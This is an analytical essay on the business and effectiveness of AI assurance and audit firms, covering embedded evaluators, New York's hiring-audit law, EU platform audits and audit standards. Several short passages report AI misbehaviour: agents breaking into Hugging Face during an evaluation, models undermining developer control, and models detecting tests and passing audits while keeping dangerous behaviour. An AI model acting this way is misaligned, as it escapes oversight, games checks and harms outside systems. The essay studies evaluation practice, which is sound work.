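Accenture's promise is the closest any of the six firms comes to the surplus mechanism. $200 million is only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But most of that revenue comes from consulting and technology services, so even if the money arrives and pays for research, it won't show that compliance work can support research at a firm with revenue of £4 million. Accenture also expects to be paid for its work, which Anthropic will fund directly for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. METR is discussing taking part in the scheme using its own funds.

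On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for stricter independence. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, since Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models.

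The condition could also affect Apollo Research, which says it is offering its monitoring product, Watcher, first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. If a frontier developer became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would no longer meet the letter's standard for evaluating that developer, though it could still sell to banks. A strict independence rule would therefore make it harder to fund research by selling products to the companies whose models most need studying.

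Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a pilot for such work. The six researchers will spend four months there, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Zvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access.

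These are open questions about frontier models, and the reports should make some of the answers public, so the pilot counts as frontier safety research. But it is a small project, with six people working for four months. That is two years of one person's work, or about £300,000 at the lower cost used earlier. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo for it. The assessment by Transluce, another evaluator, lasts six weeks, although Zvi reports that a longer one may follow in 2027. A firm can't plan several years of research around engagements this short unless it has other money or a good chance of repeat business.

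### New methods or fixed tests

A legal duty to test would give assurance firms repeat business, but it risks fixing the testing methods too early. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI judges the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it considers them valuable for checking companies' claims.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that nobody had worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI properly, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

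In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If a law passed in 2025 had required only a final-checkpoint test, OpenAI could have fully complied and the attack would still have happened. Evaluators would have earned a steady income from running that test and might have had little reason to replace it.

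Apollo Research favours assessments of whole training runs, in which outsiders would look at intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The methods for such assessments are far from ready, so evaluators would have to invent a good deal.

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. Even if a law requires such investigations,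 someone still has to fund the research into how to do them.

Whether a mandate pays for safety research depends largely on how legislators write it. New York's hiring law prescribes a single ratio, which makes audits cheap and easy to compare but leaves auditors no research to do. A law could instead require the developer to defend a claim, such as "training did not encourage this model to undermine its successors", and an outsider to test it by the best available method. Apollo Research proposed claim-based assessments in September 2026. The EU code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods has a similar advantage, because the standard rises as the science improves.

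Open-ended rules would make it harder for regulators to compare two developers, and a developer could choose an evaluator with low standards and call its methods the best available. Price competition could also lead firms to drop research, even under a well-written rule, because a firm that spends nothing on new methods can charge less than its rivals and still satisfy the regulator.

A shared fund would help pay for safety research. Suppose a law led to ten assessments a year at £500,000 each, or £5 million in total, and the regulator set aside a fifth for developing new methods. That £1 million would pay for six or seven researchers at £150,000 each, more than twice as many as the hypothetical compliance firm could afford from its 10% surplus. The regulator could also require them to publish, and the funding wouldn't depend on any owner choosing research over sales.

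## Whether governance paperwork is being sold as safety

The relabelling claim is harsher than the subsidy claim and combines two separate accusations. One is mislabelling, meaning that firms describe compliance paperwork as frontier safety. The other is ineffectiveness, meaning that the work doesn't make even ordinary systems safer.

Mislabelling a service and selling an ineffective one are separate faults. A firm could describe a useless audit honestly, or advertise a useful privacy audit as protection against rogue AI. A critic has to compare what a firm advertises with what it delivers to prove mislabelling, whereas proving ineffectiveness requires evidence of what happened to AI systems, and to the people they affect, after an audit.

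### What the firms claim to sell

Holistic AI seems to depend more on compliance work than the other five firms do, but it sells that work as governance rather than safety. It calls itself a "governance backbone", and in its 2023 description of its audits it offered to identify risks and meet clients' governance and compliance needs. The word "safety" appears in that description only in the name of one of the government's regulatory principles, "Safety, Security & Robustness", under which the company describes checking how a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar data. Nothing in the description concerns severe risks from frontier models.

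Holistic AI uses the word "audit" more loosely. It promised "deep technical, quantitative analysis", but it let the client choose how deep the audit went and whether it covered one risk or all five. An employer worried about bias could therefore order a check of robustness alone and truthfully say that an outside firm had audited its software. Holistic AI could also give conditional assurance while the client still had fixes to make on higher-risk processes. People who hear that a system has passed an audit still don't know which risks the client paid the auditor to examine.

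Faculty comes closer to mislabelling. Its entry in the government's catalogue of suppliers is titled "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety", but most of what it lists is advice and training for organisations that already use AI. A buyer who knew about Faculty's research for AISI might expect something similar. Still, people also use "safety" for ordinary products, and the entry lists what the buyer gets. Faculty would be mislabelling the service if it counted the income as evidence of its commitment to frontier research.

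Watcher is the Apollo product whose safety label is most open to doubt, because Hobbhahn had no proof that such products help against extreme risks when he argued for them. If he is wrong, Apollo will have sold useful business software, not governance paperwork, under an exaggerated safety label.

Mindgard sells security testing and Advai sells tests of how AI systems fail. Neither description is a claim about frontier safety. A proper check would compare all the firms' current advertising with a sample of their reports to clients, which are mostly private. The search did not cover accusations against particular British firms, so somebody may have accused one of them of mislabelling its work. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* criticises Apollo for doing work that helps AI companies, not for selling paperwork as safety.

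### New York's hiring audits

The best field evidence on ineffectiveness comes from New York City's Local Law 144, a hiring law that took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI. Holistic AI, one of the six firms, has a direct interest in the law because it sells these audits. After a public hearing on the city's draft rules, it wrote that employers "must partner with a third-party auditor such as Holistic AI". The argument that companies shouldn't audit themselves is good, but it also brings Holistic AI customers.

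For *Code & conduct* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with Data & Society, an American research organisation, to interview people who had carried out these audits or knew how the law came about. The report gives its sample as 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives 17 people from 42 invitations. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and the big consulting firms weren't doing these audits at the time.

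The Institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. By March 2024, the researchers could find published audits from only about 20 of the city's roughly 200,000 employers.

That comparison is now out of date, because *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits that employers had published by early November 2024. It was also always a bit unfair, because many of the 200,000 employers presumably don't use hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides a more useful figure. In that study, 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 (under 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software.

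Even this figure doesn't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and one interviewee pointed out that an employer can always say a human makes the final click. An early draft of the law placed the duty on the companies that build the tools. *Code & conduct* blames lobbying for the change, while a footnote in *Auditing Work* attributes it mainly to the city's lack of jurisdiction over developers based elsewhere.

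### What the auditors could not see

The calculation in these audits is simple, but auditors had great trouble getting the data. Many employers kept no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some thought this proved they couldn't be biased. Sometimes the software vendor had the figures, and one auditor described having to be aggressive to get them. Some auditors guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the law prohibits. One client assumed that half its applicants were women.

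An assumption like that can hide the disparity the audit is meant to find. Suppose 600 women and 400 men apply, and the software selects 100 of each. The selection rate is 16.7% for women and 25% for men, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. If the auditor assumes 500 applicants of each sex, both rates become 20% and the ratio is 1.0.

The city's rules fix the formula, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the auditor or a standards body has to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

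The client also controls what the public sees. Some auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had finished reports that employers then decided not to publish. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American employers worry about anything below 0.8 because federal regulators treat it as a possible sign of discrimination. One interviewee with experience at a software vendor said everybody was scared of publishing a lower figure. If so, the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

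The law treats auditors as independent if they have no financial stake in the tool or the employer's results, so the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that this gives auditors reason to be only as independent as the rules require. It warns of "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from a harm or helps to excuse it. The interviews offer some support for this. Auditors saw the employer or vendor as their client, and one person whose company prepares employers for audits did not think the company also had a duty to meet job applicants' needs.

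An employer that publishes a terrible ratio can keep using the software. The law sets fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for failing to publish the report or the notice, but some clients waited to see whether anyone would collect them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

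### From New York to London

The New York evidence counts more heavily against the law than against auditing. The interviews explain why the law was unlikely to make hiring fairer, but they can't show whether it did. That would require comparing hiring before and after audits, or between employers with and without them. The auditors also reported some benefits, saying that they now had a standard test and that some clients had improved their wider handling of AI and data. These claims may well be true, though auditors have an interest in making them.

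The studies also do not show whether Holistic AI's audits were better or worse than other firms'. The interviewees are anonymous, and a firm can do careful work even under a weak law.

British clients mostly buy audits voluntarily, so New York's legal loopholes matter less to them. Access is a problem in Britain too. The UK government reports that clients may withhold information because they fear for commercial secrets, put delivery first or don't realise how risky their systems are. The problem of publication is probably worse in Britain, because a client with no duty to publish can withhold a bad result. But a company that pays for an audit nobody required may sincerely want to know the result, or it may want a certificate to show its customers. The sources don't show how many British clients belong to each group.

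### How X changed its auditor

A client that dislikes an audit can also hire somebody else next time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit, including of how they assess and reduce risks to society. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* compares the first two rounds of audits for 19 services.

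Three big accountancy networks (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. On risks to society, they mostly checked whether a platform had documented its procedures. For example, a platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this but did not say whether a particular launch should have required an extra assessment.

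FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on these duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It also objected to X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could also create risk.

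X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the European Commission, which was already investigating the company, might reach a different view. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) had warned that developers may ignore audit recommendations that threaten their business. X went further and replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice, so the second audit contained no conclusion on those duties.

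Albert thinks X could have predicted this. That's a reasonable inference, though X may have had other motives. The law doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and some European audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. AliExpress switched as well. X couldn't erase the first report, which remains public. But the case shows that the law allows a company to replace an auditor who criticises it with one who will probably say nothing.

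None of the six British firms is known to do these audits, but all of them face the same pressure whenever a client chooses and pays them. The pressure should be strongest at Apollo, which depends heavily on OpenAI for its testing work, but the little evidence available suggests otherwise. Anthropic returned to Apollo for Claude Opus 4.6 even after Apollo's unflattering findings on an early version of Claude Opus 4. This pressure may do more damage in ordinary compliance work, because people would notice if a frontier developer dropped a well-known evaluator after a bad result, but nobody would notice if a bank dropped the author of a confidential report.

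Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and found that their institutional design varies widely. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account. Who appoints the auditor and who can punish the client may matter as much as the quality of the test.

### Where the 38% comes from

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government warned that not all assurance tools on the market reduce risk effectively. It cited a finding that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. The original study was not about companies such as Holistic AI, although the finding appears to criticise them.

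The figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Kaye and Dixon looked mainly at tools that governments and international bodies had published, such as a Chilean procedure for buying AI, self-assessment systems from Canada and Dubai, and testing software from Singapore. They counted guidance documents and questionnaires as tools. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three fairness and explainability measures that academic research had found problematic for judging AI systems.

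The review covered 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. The 38% is therefore presumably seven of the 18 (38.9%), and one tool more or fewer would have changed the figure by more than five percentage points. The sample was also not random.

The government changed the finding when it cited it in the roadmap. Kaye and Dixon counted tools that mention a doubtful measure, while the government wrote of tools that may use one. More importantly, the government cited a study of mostly public tools in a passage about what private firms sell. The 38% is not an estimate of the share of British assurance products that are faulty.

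It does have some bearing on British firms, because a firm that builds its product on official guidance can copy the mistakes in it. Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 items with such measures in the OECD's catalogue of tools. Holistic AI's platform is also in that catalogue, but it is unclear whether it was one of the 12, or whether the OECD had listed it by then. Someone would have to examine the platform to find out whether it misuses a measure.

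### How an audit can do harm

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that auditing without credible, independent standards can do active harm. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

They start from the idea that it must be possible to fail an audit. In accounting, an auditor who finds a serious misstatement reports it even if the company then corrects the figure, because a company that misled its auditor once may have done so elsewhere. AI developers often treat testing as part of development. The tester finds a dangerous behaviour, the developer trains it away, and the public hears only that the model has passed. The fault may be gone, but nobody outside learns that the developer built an unsafe system, and other companies don't learn how to avoid the same fault.

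If a rule caps a bias score and reducing bias costs money, companies have reason to reduce it only until the score is just under the cap. Manheim and colleagues also worry that if a developer repeatedly tests an advanced system against simple audits, the system may learn to pass them while keeping the dangerous behaviour. Apollo has encountered a version of this problem in models that detect when they are being tested.

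Standards also go out of date. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it changed within a year, so a safety standard from 2022 would have been quite inadequate by the end of 2023. An audit against an outdated standard can leave buyers more confident than no audit would.

The argument fits Holistic AI's audits in one respect, because the same team recommends the fixes and issues the final declaration. If the final report records what was wrong at the start, Manheim and colleagues should have few objections. If the client shows outsiders only the declaration, the audit has helped the client fix its system, but the public learns very little from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that one organisation prepare a client for an audit and another certify the result, which would remove part of the problem.

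The argument's weakness is that it relies mostly on analogies with accounting, aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Manheim and colleagues don't measure any harm from an AI audit or compare audited systems with unaudited ones. A private audit that gets a leaking database fixed makes people safer even if the public learns nothing from it. Manheim and colleagues also make no accusation against any British assurance firm. Their examples of companies that undermine independent scrutiny include OpenAI and Microsoft, and they cite a 2021 proposal on auditing by Holistic AI's co-founder, Adriano Koshiyama, and colleagues without criticising it.

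Their remedy is a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, involving developers, auditors, regulators and the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar body for frontier developers, to stop audits turning into a "checkbox exercise". The body would accredit auditors and could fine them. It could inspect their work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which tests quality much better than asking whether the client was satisfied.

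Much of the field still lacked independent standards in 2026. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews writing on audits of whole AI systems and finds that over half the documents don't specify the auditor's role. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals that no one had carried out. Practitioners told the *Going pro?* researchers that the one well-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was too vague to apply consistently. So the conditions that Manheim and colleagues describe exist, but it is still unclear how much damage they do.

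### The case for the paperwork

Bias, privacy leaks and security failures already hurt people, so a firm that prevents them does valuable work even if none of it involves frontier models. This answers the objection that only frontier research is worthwhile, but it doesn't excuse a firm that mislabels its services. It also doesn't show that audits are effective, which would require evidence that they prevent these failures.

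A better defence of governance paperwork is that it creates records. A regulator, a court or a later auditor can't investigate a system that nobody knew was in use, so a register of a company's AI tools can be useful later even though compiling it makes nothing safer at the time. In New York, a rejected applicant who sued an employer could use the audit as evidence, although the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks this puts a heavy burden on the applicant. The New York auditors would also have done better work if employers had kept proper records of who applied.

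This answers part of the charge of ineffectiveness if the records are accurate and someone independent can read them. Neither is guaranteed, because much of the information in Holistic AI's platform comes from clients' own answers, and a private company can usually decide who sees the results.

Industry bodies deny that assurance is box-ticking. techUK has insisted that assurance is "Not a compliance checkbox", but its members sell assurance, and the slogan describes what good assurance should be rather than what clients usually get. techUK does seem to take the danger seriously, since it has warned about ethics work drifting into compliance. Its denial doesn't settle either accusation without evidence about what firms advertise, what they deliver and what their clients then do.

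Firms could supply some of that evidence without naming a client. Holistic AI, for instance, could publish how many audits it completed in a year, how many found a serious problem, and how many of those problems the client had fixed by the time the auditors checked again. A high repair rate wouldn't prove that the audits caused the repairs, since some clients would have found the faults themselves. But if clients rarely fixed anything, it would be hard to argue that the audits had made their systems safer.
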